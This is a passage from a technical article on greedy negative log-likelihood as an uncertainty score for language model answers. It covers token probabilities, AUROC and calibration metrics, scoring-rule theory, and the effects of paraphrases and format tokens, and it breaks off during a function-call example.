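# Greedy negative log-likelihood as an uncertainty score, and which tokens to count

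## Token probabilities, greedy answers and how a confidence score is judged

Greedy negative log-likelihood (G-NLL) measures how uncertain a language model is about an answer it has written. The model computes a probability for each word or piece of a word as it writes. G-NLL is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign flipped, so lower probabilities give a higher score.

Such a score helps people decide whether to trust an answer, since language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. G-NLL also takes little compute because it uses the probabilities the model produces while writing a single answer, whereas many competing methods make the model answer the same question about ten times and compare the results.

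A written answer usually contains more than the requested fact. A model may write "The capital of France is Paris" when only the last word is in doubt. It may also wrap that word in brackets and field names for another program to read, or reason for a page before giving it. A plain sum of negative log-likelihoods includes all of these tokens. Whether it should depends on what the score is for and how we evaluate it.

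### From token probabilities to a whole answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In current models, the vocabulary has well over a hundred thousand entries. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into a probability distribution for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

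The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule of probability. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

The factor for position $t$ can be shortened to $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the answer tokens before position $t$. Because each factor is conditional on those earlier tokens, the formula does not assume that the tokens are independent. For example, "Beethoven" is close to certain once the model has written "Ludwig van", but much less so at the start of a sentence.

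The decoding method determines how the program picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. Beam search keeps several partial answers, say five, extends all of them, and retains the five with the highest probability so far.

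Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A but 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36. Checking every path is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{25}$ possible strings of five tokens.

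In practice, using the greedy answer in place of the most probable one seems to lose little. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) tested this on artificial distributions with 20 tokens and answers of length four, which are small enough to find the true maximum, and greedy decoding usually came close to it. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the negative log-likelihood of a greedy answer separated right answers from wrong ones clearly better than that of a randomly sampled answer. Beam search improved on greedy decoding only a little and took several times as much computation.

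### The sum, the mean and the maximum

Long products of probabilities become tiny, so it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The scores that recur throughout this literature are

$$\text{G-NLL} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

$$\text{mean NLL} = \frac{\text{G-NLL}}{T}, \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp(\text{mean NLL}),$$

$$\text{maximum token NLL} = \max_{t}\,\bigl[-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr],$$

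with all logarithms natural and all tokens taken from the greedy answer. The maximum depends only on the least probable token. Some papers use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it the minimum token log-probability.

Take the question of when the Titanic sank, and suppose the greedy answer has three tokens:

| Token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
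| April | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 1912 | 0.80 | 0.223 |

G-NLL is 1.022. The mean negative log-likelihood per token is 0.341, which gives a perplexity of 1.41, roughly as if the model had chosen evenly among 1.41 options at every step. The highest value for a single token is 0.693, for the day of the month.

None of these quantities is new. Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales worked with length-normalized measures in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020; conference version 2021). According to *MARS* (2024), the reason for dividing by length is that longer sequences tend to have lower probabilities. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty methods, made the undivided version a standard baseline under the name maximum sequence probability (MSP). MSP belongs to a family of scores that need little compute, and *LM-Polygraph* describes their quality as usually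 rather low. Aichberger and colleagues named the greedy approximation G-NLL and argued from the theory of scoring rules that the likelihood of the single most probable answer is a principled measure of uncertainty.

### Why the probability of the string is not the probability of being right

Exponentiating undoes the logarithm, so $\exp(-1.022) = 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. This is the probability that the model, sampling at temperature 1, would write exactly "15 April 1912". The product should also include the probability of the end marker, because the model has to stop there, but the example assumes this probability is 1.

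The greedy string's probability of 0.36 can be higher or lower than the probability that the answer is correct. It may be far too low because the same date can be written in many ways, such as "April 15, 1912" or "It sank on 15 April 1912". If the other wordings together have probability 0.59, the model gives the right date a total probability of 0.95, although the greedy string accounts for only 0.36.

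Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with this by adding up strings. They define a function $B$ that maps each string to its meaning, and take the probability of a meaning $k$ to be

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(z) = k} p(z \mid x).$$

This sum, the probability of the meaning, can't be computed exactly, so the researchers estimate it by sampling many answers and using a second model to reduce each to a short canonical form. For base models, which are trained only to predict text, the resulting confidence closely matches accuracy, provided the answers are single words or sentences. This no longer holds after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, or when the model reasons step by step before answering.

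The string probability can also be too high. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose training text repeats the same mistake will write that mistake with high probability. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) go further in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, stating that nothing the model computes during generation is the probability that the whole answer is correct.

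Length normalization does not help here. The exponential of minus the mean NLL is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.71 in the example. This looks more like a confidence level than 0.36 does, but it is not the probability of any event. *MARS* notes that these normalized values do not form a probability distribution over answers.

### Ranking: AUROC and selective prediction

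Even if the score is not a probability of correctness, it may still be a good indicator of wrong answers. To test this, researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, record the score for each response, and label each response right or wrong. The labelling rule, called the correctness function, may compare the response's words with a reference answer or use a second model as a judge.

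The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0. Suppose five answers have G-NLL values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 2.3, and the answers at 0.9 and 2.3 are wrong. The three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. The score orders every pair correctly except the right answer at 1.0 and the wrong one at 0.9, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The same value is the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the acceptance threshold varies, which is where the name comes from.

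Selective prediction is closer to what a user would do with the score. The system acts on an answer only if its uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions it acts on. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, raises accuracy on the answers the system acts on. One can report the coverage at a required accuracy or summarize the whole trade-off in one number. *LM-Polygraph* uses the prediction rejection ratio, which divides the gain from rejecting the most uncertain outputs first by the gain from rejecting the worst outputs first. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

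AUROC can hide much of what matters to a system with an accuracy target. Alves and Vermeersch tested several scores on answers from Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters. It answered 81% of the questions correctly, almost all of them from the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. The average token log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.80. With a 90% accuracy target, the system could use this score to act on 71.8% of the answers, but at 95% that coverage fell to 15.4%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a strict target depends only on the highest-ranked answers, where a few confident errors can sharply reduce coverage.

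Flaws in the correctness function affect all of these figures. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, graded GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA by word overlap and varied how much overlap counted as correct. With a cut-off below 0.2, negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other uncertainty measures; above 0.8 it was the best. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out that if a fraction $q$ of the labels flips at random, an AUROC of $A$ becomes $A(1-2q) + q$. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers and 10% flips, 0.80 drops to 0.74. Random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but, on average, don't change the ranking of the methods. Systematic errors are worse because they can favour one method over another.

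### Calibration: ECE and the Brier score

A score is calibrated if its values mean what they appear to mean: among answers with confidence 0.8, 80% are right. The common measure is the expected calibration error, ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

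G-NLL ranges from zero to infinity, so computing its ECE requires converting it to a number between 0 and 1. The obvious conversion, $\exp(-\text{G-NLL})$, gives the probability of the generated string. Using this to compute ECE means treating it as the probability that the answer is correct, so a poor ECE is partly due to the conversion.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out two problems with ECE. Its value depends on the choice of bins, and giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy can push it towards zero. If a model is right 81% of the time, assigning 81% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user judge which answers are more likely to be right.

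The Brier score is harder to game. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2 \approx \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}.$$

The decomposition on the right uses the same bins as ECE, and is approximate because confidence varies a little inside each bin. With $\bar y$ for the overall accuracy, its parts are

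$$\text{REL} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2,$$

$$\text{RES} = \sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\bar y\bigr)^2, \qquad \text{UNC} = \bar y(1-\bar y).$$

Reliability (REL) is a squared version of the calibration error, and lower is better. Resolution (RES) measures how far the accuracy in each bin is from the overall accuracy, and higher is better. It is high when some bins contain mostly right answers and others mostly mistakes. Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on how often the model is right, so no confidence score can change it. Reporting 81% every time gives zero reliability error and zero resolution, so the Brier score equals UNC.

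Calibration gets little attention outside the field that studies it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### What rescaling can repair

AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers by certainty, so any strictly monotone rescaling leaves it unchanged. In the example of five answers with scores from 0.2 to 2.3, halving the scores, squaring them, or replacing each score $s$ with the confidence $\exp(-s)$ keeps the answers in the same order of certainty. The same five of the six pairs are ranked correctly, and AUROC remains 5/6. Coverage at a given accuracy does not change either, because the threshold is rescaled along with the scores.

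ECE and the Brier score do change, and sometimes enormously. A standard repair is Platt scaling, which takes a confidence $\hat p$ and replaces it by

$$\hat p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(\hat p) + b\bigr),$$

where $\text{logit}(\hat p) = \log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$, $\sigma$ is its inverse, and the two constants $a$ and $b$ come from a fit to answers with known labels. For positive $a$ the map is increasing. A related one-parameter method, temperature scaling, was already the most effective remedy in many of the tests in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017).

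Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling to all their scores. These included the token log-probability, the output of a small classifier they trained on the model's internal activations, the model's judgment of the answer in a separate call, and a confidence figure that the model wrote next to its answer.

| Score | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
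| Classifier on activations | 0.22 | 0.006 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Token log-probability | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Model as judge | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Confidence written with the answer | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

Before rescaling, ECE ranked the scores in nearly the reverse of the table's order. The two prompted scores looked best because they clustered near the overall accuracy, and the classifier looked worst. Rescaling with two fitted constants removed almost all of the classifier's calibration error and lowered its Brier score from 0.16, which was no better than a constant guess, to 0.09. The same rescaling gave the model's written-out confidence an equally good ECE, but that score was still useless as a filter.

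Anyone with a few labelled answers can therefore improve calibration easily, though the improvement may not carry over to other datasets. At a fixed acceptance threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers that the unscaled classifier accepted were right on the original questions, but only 88% were right on six other datasets. Improving the ranking requires new information about the individual answers, or better use of the existing information.

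Switching from the sum to the mean can reorder answers, because each sum is divided by the number of tokens in that answer. The date of the Titanic has a sum of 1.02 and a mean of 0.34, while a one-token answer with probability 0.6 has 0.51 for both. The one-token answer is therefore more certain than the date by the sum, but less certain by the mean. Leaving some tokens out of the count can also reorder answers. The better order is not obvious in advance. In the *LM-Polygraph* tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, the sum beat perplexity on conversational question answering, with a prediction rejection ratio of 0.35 against 0.11, but lost to it on German-to-English translation, 0.32 against 0.41.

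## Theory: why the likelihood of the greedy answer can measure uncertainty

The *LM-Polygraph* library made the undivided sum a standard baseline without explaining why it should measure uncertainty. Aichberger and colleagues offered an explanation in an ICLR 2026 paper. They start from how probability forecasts are graded and arrive at the probability of a model's most likely answer as the measure. Their argument holds exactly for the most likely of all possible answers. Greedy decoding only approximates that answer, so using the greedy answer needs a separate justification.

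### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability forecast against what happens. A forecaster announces a distribution $P$, an outcome $y$ occurs, and the rule assigns a penalty $S(P, y)$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who believes $Q$ can't do better, on average, than to announce $Q$. With penalties (they use rewards, which reverses the inequality), the condition is

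$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[S(Q,y)] \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[S(P,y)] \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q.$$

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $P = Q$.

The logarithmic score, $-\log P(y)$, is strictly proper. The zero-one score gives a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the one that the forecast rated most probable, and 1 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 0.61 for announcing 0.7 and 1.39 for announcing 0.99. Under the zero-one score, it is 0.3 for both, because both forecasts rate rain as the more probable outcome. The zero-one score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, since announcing the true belief minimises the expected penalty but so do other forecasts.

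Some natural-looking rules fail even the weaker condition. Suppose the forecaster's score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Her honest forecast of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average, while a claim of certainty scores 0.70. Gneiting and Raftery reject this linear score for that reason.

### Splitting the expected penalty

To apply this to text, Aichberger and colleagues treat a complete answer as the outcome. They draw answers from the model whose uncertainty they want to know, with parameters $w$, and write $p_w(y)$ for the probability that it gives to answer $y$ after the prompt. The forecaster under examination should be the true model, which nobody has. They replace it with an average over every possible setting of the parameters, $\tilde w$, each weighted by how probable the training data make it. The expected penalty is the total uncertainty. Adding and subtracting the penalty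 that the given model would receive on its own answers splits it in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}[S(p_{\tilde w}, y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}[S(p_w, y)]}_{\text{entropy term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w}[S(p_{\tilde w}, y) - S(p_w, y)]}_{\text{divergence term}}.$$

The entropy term, or aleatoric uncertainty, is the randomness in the given model's output. "Aleatoric" has a narrower meaning here than in most of statistics, where it refers to noise in the world. The divergence term, or epistemic uncertainty, is the extra penalty that arises because other plausible models would have made different forecasts. It is never negative because the scoring rule is proper.

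So far the algebra works for any proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, the entropy term becomes the predictive entropy,

$$H = -\sum_y p_w(y) \log p_w(y),$$

and the divergence term becomes an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The sum runs over every possible answer, so in practice researchers estimate it from a handful of sampled answers. Semantic entropy is the same formula applied to meanings. A second model groups the sampled answers that mean the same thing, and the sum runs over the groups.

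The zero-one score leads somewhere simpler. Write $y^*$ for the given model's most likely answer. The penalty is 0 if the sampled answer is $y^*$ and 1 if it is anything else, and the model samples $y^*$ with probability $p_w(y^*)$. The average penalty, and so the entropy term, is

$$1 - p_w(y^*).$$

No sum over other answers remains. This is one minus the maximum sequence probability, the quantity behind the older baseline.

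The measures can be compared using an example from *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026). Asked for the capital of Scotland, a model may answer "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh" or, by an unlucky draw, "Glasgow". Suppose these answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first two have the same meaning, so that meaning has a total probability of 0.8.

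| Scoring rule | Applied to strings | Applied to meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Predictive entropy: 1.03 | Semantic entropy: 0.50 |
| Zero-one | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |

Aichberger and colleagues prefer the zero-one score because it needs only one answer, but work on ordinary classifiers gives a better reason. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, proved that in selective prediction it is best to accept the cases with the lowest expected loss first. If the user's loss is the number of mistakes, an uncertainty measure built from the zero-one score suits the task better than one built from the logarithmic score. In their experiment with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained to identify types of forest cover, matching the measure to the loss also gave the best order. The benefit was largest when the loss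 counted mistakes.

### What a score that is not strictly proper misses

The zero-one measure depends only on the top answer's probability, so it can't distinguish a model that splits its probability evenly between two answers from a model that gives 0.5 to one answer and 0.1 to each of five others. Both have a value of 0.5, although their predictive entropies are 0.69 and 1.50. If the probabilities are right, the risk of accepting the top answer is the same in both cases, so the measure is enough for deciding whether to accept it. But it doesn't show how many other answers are plausible.

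The divergence term loses more under the zero-one score. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that if a scoring rule is not strictly proper, its divergence can be at its minimum even when the two distributions differ. If every plausible model ranks the same answer first, the zero-one divergence is zero, even if some models give that answer a probability of 0.4 and others 0.99. This makes it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues trained an ensemble of image classifiers on photographs of ten kinds of object and used the divergence term to pick out pictures of house numbers. The logarithmic version had an AUROC of 0.872 and the zero-one version 0.776. But the zero-one version was the best of the three they tried for choosing which unlabelled images to send to a human annotator, because only disagreement about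 the top label mattered for that task.

G-NLL leaves the divergence term out altogether, so these results bear on it only indirectly.

### The logarithm and min-entropy

Aichberger and colleagues do not report $1 - p_w(y^*)$ itself. They take the negative logarithm of the probability,

$$M = -\log p_w(y^*) = -\max_y \sum_{t} \log p_w(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

The proportionality sign between $M$ and $1 - p_w(y^*)$ is too strong, because their ratio changes with the probability. When the probability is 0.9, $1 - p_w(y^*)$ is 0.10 and $M$ is 0.11. At 0.36 they are 0.64 and 1.02, and at 0.001 they are 0.999 and 6.91. The logarithm preserves the order of the answers, so both quantities give the same AUROC and selective prediction results. Their averages over many questions differ, because a few very improbable answers can dominate the average on the logarithmic scale.

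Information theorists know $M$ as the min-entropy. It belongs to a family that Alfréd Rényi defined in 1961,

$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_y p_w(y)^\alpha,$$

in which $\alpha \to 1$ gives the ordinary predictive entropy and $\alpha \to \infty$ gives the min-entropy. Larger values of $\alpha$ put more weight on the likeliest answers. The min-entropy can never exceed the predictive entropy, since the predictive entropy is an average of $-\log p_w(y)$ over all answers and no answer has a smaller value than $y^*$.

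That inequality also exposes the measure to criticism, because a lower bound can be a loose one. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, derived a tighter bound from the $K$ most probable answers, with probabilities $p_1 \ge \dots \ge p_K$:

$$H \ge -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p_K}.$$

With $K = 1$ the right-hand side is the min-entropy. In the Edinburgh example it is 0.69 for $K = 1$, 0.95 for $K = 2$ and the full 1.03 for $K = 3$. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a score based on a single answer leaves out other plausible ones. Over 15 combinations of models and question sets, their score had a mean AUROC of 0.739, against 0.715 for the single most likely answer. About two thirds of that difference comes from Llama 2 13B on two of the three question sets. Their method requires ten generated answers per question and a threshold tuned on about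 a hundred labelled examples. A closer approximation to predictive entropy is an improvement only if predictive entropy is the right target, and under the zero-one argument it is not.

### From the best answer to the greedy answer

Finding $y^*$ would require a search through every possible answer. Aichberger and colleagues therefore move the maximum inside the sum:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max_{y_t} p_w(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \approx M.$$

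Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. The resulting answer can't be more probable than $y^*$, so G-NLL can't be lower than the min-entropy. However, G-NLL is not a lower bound on predictive entropy. As an extreme example, suppose a model begins a full sentence with probability 0.51 and then has 1,000 equally likely ways to finish it, or else gives a fixed one-word answer with probability 0.49. Greedy decoding chooses the sentence because its opening is more probable, and the G-NLL is 7.58. This is higher than both the min-entropy, which is 0.71 and comes from the one-word answer, and the predictive entropy, which is 4.22.

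The token probabilities from greedy decoding are sometimes enough to prove that the greedy answer is the most likely one. Any other answer must first differ from it at some step, and the probability of that other answer is at most the probability of the shared beginning times that of the runner-up token. If the greedy answer's probability is at least as high as this product at every step, no other answer is more likely. For example, the greedy date "15 April 1912", with token probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.80, has a total probability of 0.36. No string is more likely if no other opening token has a probability above 0.36, since strings that differ only at later steps have a probability of at most 0.09. An answer with a probability above one half is always the most likely, so it needs no check. Long answers seldom pass the check, because their total probability may be 0.01 or less, and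 a runner-up first token with a probability of a few percent then makes the check inconclusive.

### How many samples each measure needs

Aichberger and colleagues also argue that the maximum answer probability is easier to estimate than the entropy. Their theorem compares estimators of the two quantities that both use $N$ answers sampled from a distribution $q$, which may differ from the model's own distribution $p$, for instance because of a lower temperature. The estimator of the maximum takes the highest model probability among the sampled answers. The entropy estimator averages their log-probabilities, weighted to correct for the difference between $p$ and $q$.

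For the maximum, fix a tolerance $\epsilon$ and consider all answers whose log-probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best. Let $P_\epsilon$ be their total probability under $p$, let $Q_\epsilon$ be their total under $q$, and let $C_\epsilon = P_\epsilon / Q_\epsilon$. The estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{C_\epsilon}{P_\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

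The estimate fails only if all $N$ samples fall outside the good set, which happens with probability $(1 - Q_\epsilon)^N$. Requiring this probability to be at most $\delta$ gives the bound.

For the entropy, suppose every log-probability lies between $a$ and $b$, and the ratio $p(y)/q(y)$ never exceeds $C$. The same guarantee then holds if

$$N \ge \frac{(b-a)^2 C^2}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

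This comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on how far the average of bounded random numbers can stray from its expected value.

For example, suppose we sample directly from the model, so that both correction factors are 1, and want an error of at most 0.5 with 95% confidence. Ten samples are enough to estimate the maximum if the answers with log-probabilities within 0.5 of the best have a total probability of 0.3. The entropy bound requires 2,952 samples if log-probabilities range from −20 to 0.

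The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the maximum. Both formulas give a sufficient number of samples, which may be more than necessary, and Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst case for how the log-probabilities vary within their range. The bound for the maximum also grows when probability is spread thinly over many answers. If the near-best answers have a total probability of 0.005, the bound rises from ten samples to 600. One would expect this for long free-form answers, though the entropy bound grows there too, since a longer answer widens the range from $a$ to $b$.

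More importantly, the theorem covers the best of $N$ random samples, while G-NLL uses one greedy answer. Treating greedy decoding as a sampling distribution does not help, because it puts all its probability on a single string. $Q_\epsilon$ is then 1 if that string is near the maximum and 0 if it isn't, and we don't know which. The case for greedy decoding therefore has to come from experiments.

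### The simulation, and what it implies for long answers

Aichberger and colleagues tested greedy decoding on artificial distributions with vocabularies of 20 and 100 tokens and sequence lengths of two, three and four, which gives between 400 and 100 million possible sequences. They drew the next-token probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities, with settings chosen to mimic the skewed distributions of real language models. At each step, two favoured tokens share on average about 85% of the probability with the 20-token vocabulary and about 47% with the 100-token vocabulary.

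Greedy decoding found the exact maximum in five of the six combinations of vocabulary size and length, and a beam search that kept two partial sequences found it in the sixth. This evidence is limited because greedy decoding gives the same result every time on a given distribution, and the 2,000 repetitions varied only the random samples for the other estimators. The earlier result, that greedy decoding usually comes close to the maximum with a vocabulary of 20 tokens and length four, is broader because it covers 2,000 different distributions. Entropy estimates from few samples varied widely, and the variation grew with vocabulary size and length.

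The simulation is decent evidence for answers such as a name or a date, but weak evidence for a sentence of thirty tokens. First, each extra step is another chance for greedy decoding to pass over a token with a better continuation. Second, the simulation draws every continuation from the same kind of random distribution, whatever came before. In real language, an opening such as "The" leads to many possible sentences, while a bare name may lead straight to the end of the answer. This difference misleads greedy decoding in the example with 1,000 continuations, and random draws will rarely reproduce it.

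On real questions, we can't feasibly determine the most likely answer. Beam search with five beams gained little over greedy decoding there, but it may have missed more likely answers.

### Paraphrases share the probability

The derivation concerns strings rather than the meanings a user cares about. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem for multiple-choice questions in *Surface Form Competition*. "Computer" and "PC" compete for the same limited probability, so a correct answer can score badly just because it has popular synonyms.

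The effect on ranking is easiest to see by splitting the string's probability into the probability of its meaning, $c$, and the probability of that wording given the meaning:

$$-\log p(y) = -\log p(c) - \log p(y \mid c).$$

The first part on the right is uncertainty about the fact, and the second is uncertainty about how to phrase it. If the chosen wording always had the same share of its meaning's probability, the second part would be constant and would not affect the ranking. Variation in that share between questions can distort the ranking. Suppose a model gives Edinburgh a probability of 0.9, divided evenly among five wordings. Its best string has probability 0.18 and a negative log-likelihood of 1.71, of which only 0.11 comes from uncertainty about the city. On another question, the model gives two one-word answers a probability of 0.5 each, so the best string scores 0.69. The string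 score therefore ranks the second answer as more certain, even though the model is less certain of the fact.

Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that G-NLL does not explicitly account for meaning, but their framework offers a way to do so. Applying the zero-one score to groups of equivalent answers gives one minus the probability of the most likely group, which they call the maximum cluster probability. It would score the Edinburgh question at 0.1 and the coin toss at 0.5, correctly ranking the coin toss as more uncertain. Hofman and colleagues' argument for matching the measure to the loss also favours this version, because people grade answers by their meaning and rarely want an exact copy of one particular string.

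A language model can't sample a meaning directly. One has to generate several answers and group them with another model, as for semantic entropy, which removes the advantage of needing only a single greedy answer. Aichberger and colleagues did not test the measure, and they leave open whether it can be approximated with little compute. They suggest that the string score may correlate with it.

A meaning is at least as probable as any one of its wordings, so paraphrases can make G-NLL overstate uncertainty about the meaning, but never understate it. A low G-NLL therefore shows that the model concentrates its probability on the meaning of the greedy answer, while a high one may come from doubt about the meaning or from a choice of phrasing. Asking for a short answer narrows the choice of phrasing, and Aichberger and colleagues saw the strongest results on short phrases.

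### The most likely answer can be a poor one

Research on machine translation gives a reason to distrust the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised an exact search for the most probable translation under a neural model. For more than half of the sentences in their English-to-German test set, that translation was the empty string. Beam search produced sensible translations partly because it failed to find the true maximum. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed the problem more to the search for a maximum than to the models. The most likely translations held so little of the total probability that which one ranked first was nearly arbitrary, but the distribution as a whole reproduced many statistics of real translations well.

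This is awkward for G-NLL because the theory recommends the probability of $y^*$ and uses greedy decoding as an approximation that takes less compute. If $y^*$ is an empty string, a perfect search would return the probability of the empty string, which gives a reader no information about the translation they received, so approximating the theoretical quantity more closely would make the score worse.

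One answer is that short factual questions are different. A date with probability 0.36 is not an arbitrary pick from a flat distribution. Aichberger and colleagues tested only question answering, and on trivia questions strings closer to the maximum gave better scores. Another answer is that G-NLL can be informative without approximating anything, because it is the exact negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, which is the one the user receives. The *LM-Polygraph* result for German-to-English translation fits this view, since the sum ordered the outputs much better than chance, though not as well as perplexity. On this view, however, the support for the score on long outputs is empirical, and the scoring-rule argument no longer explains why the sum should beat the mean.

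### Confident errors and the missing divergence term

Total uncertainty has two parts, and G-NLL estimates one of them. Under the zero-one score, the divergence term is

$$p_w(y^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}[p_w(\tilde y^*)],$$

where $\tilde y^*$ is the favourite answer of another plausible model. Suppose the given model gives 1912 a probability of 0.95 and 1913 a probability of 0.03. Half of the plausible models share its favourite and half prefer 1913. The total uncertainty is $1 - (0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.03) = 0.51$. The entropy term accounts for only 0.05 of that, so the score presents a date on which equally plausible models are evenly divided as nearly certain.

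The theory of selective prediction makes the omission look worse. Hofman and colleagues proved that the best ordering uses total uncertainty, and they warn that the entropy term alone can mislead. Their theorem therefore supports using the zero-one score but is evidence against the way G-NLL applies it.

Aichberger and colleagues reply that the missing term is too hard to estimate because it averages over all possible settings of billions of parameters. In practice, predictive entropy and semantic entropy omit their divergence terms for the same reason. This is a fair defence of G-NLL against its rivals, but without the omitted terms, none of the three measures total uncertainty.

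How much it matters to omit the divergence term depends on how a model's ignorance affects its output probabilities. A model that has never learned a date will often spread its probability over several dates, which raises the entropy term. A divergence term would add little on short answers from base models, where Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found that confidence in the meaning of an answer was well calibrated. But many models in use have had the kind of instruction tuning that damaged this calibration.

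Restoring the term would not catch every confident error either. If the training data repeat a false date often enough, all plausible models will favour it, and the divergence is zero. Detecting disagreement between plausible models requires a good sample of them, and Hofman and colleagues caution that a poor approximation makes the ranking that the term should improve less reliable.

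## Arithmetic: what each extra token does to a sum, a mean and a maximum

The scoring-rule argument treats the complete string as the outcome, so it gives no reason to leave out any token, even a bracket. But users care whether the answer is right, and many tokens have no bearing on that. These tokens affect the sum, the mean and the maximum differently.

### Two function calls

In function calling, a language model writes a short piece of code that another program runs, for example to book a room or transfer money. The code contains a few choices, such as the room and the day, surrounded by brackets, quotation marks and other symbols that the format requires. Suppose call A has three content tokens with probabilities 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and nine format tokens with probability 0.999 each. Its greedy negative log-likelihood is

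$$\text{G-NLL} = \underbrace{0.051 + 0.105 + 0.511}_{\text{content: }0.667} + \underbrace{9 \times 0.001}_{\text{format: }0.009} = 0.676.$$

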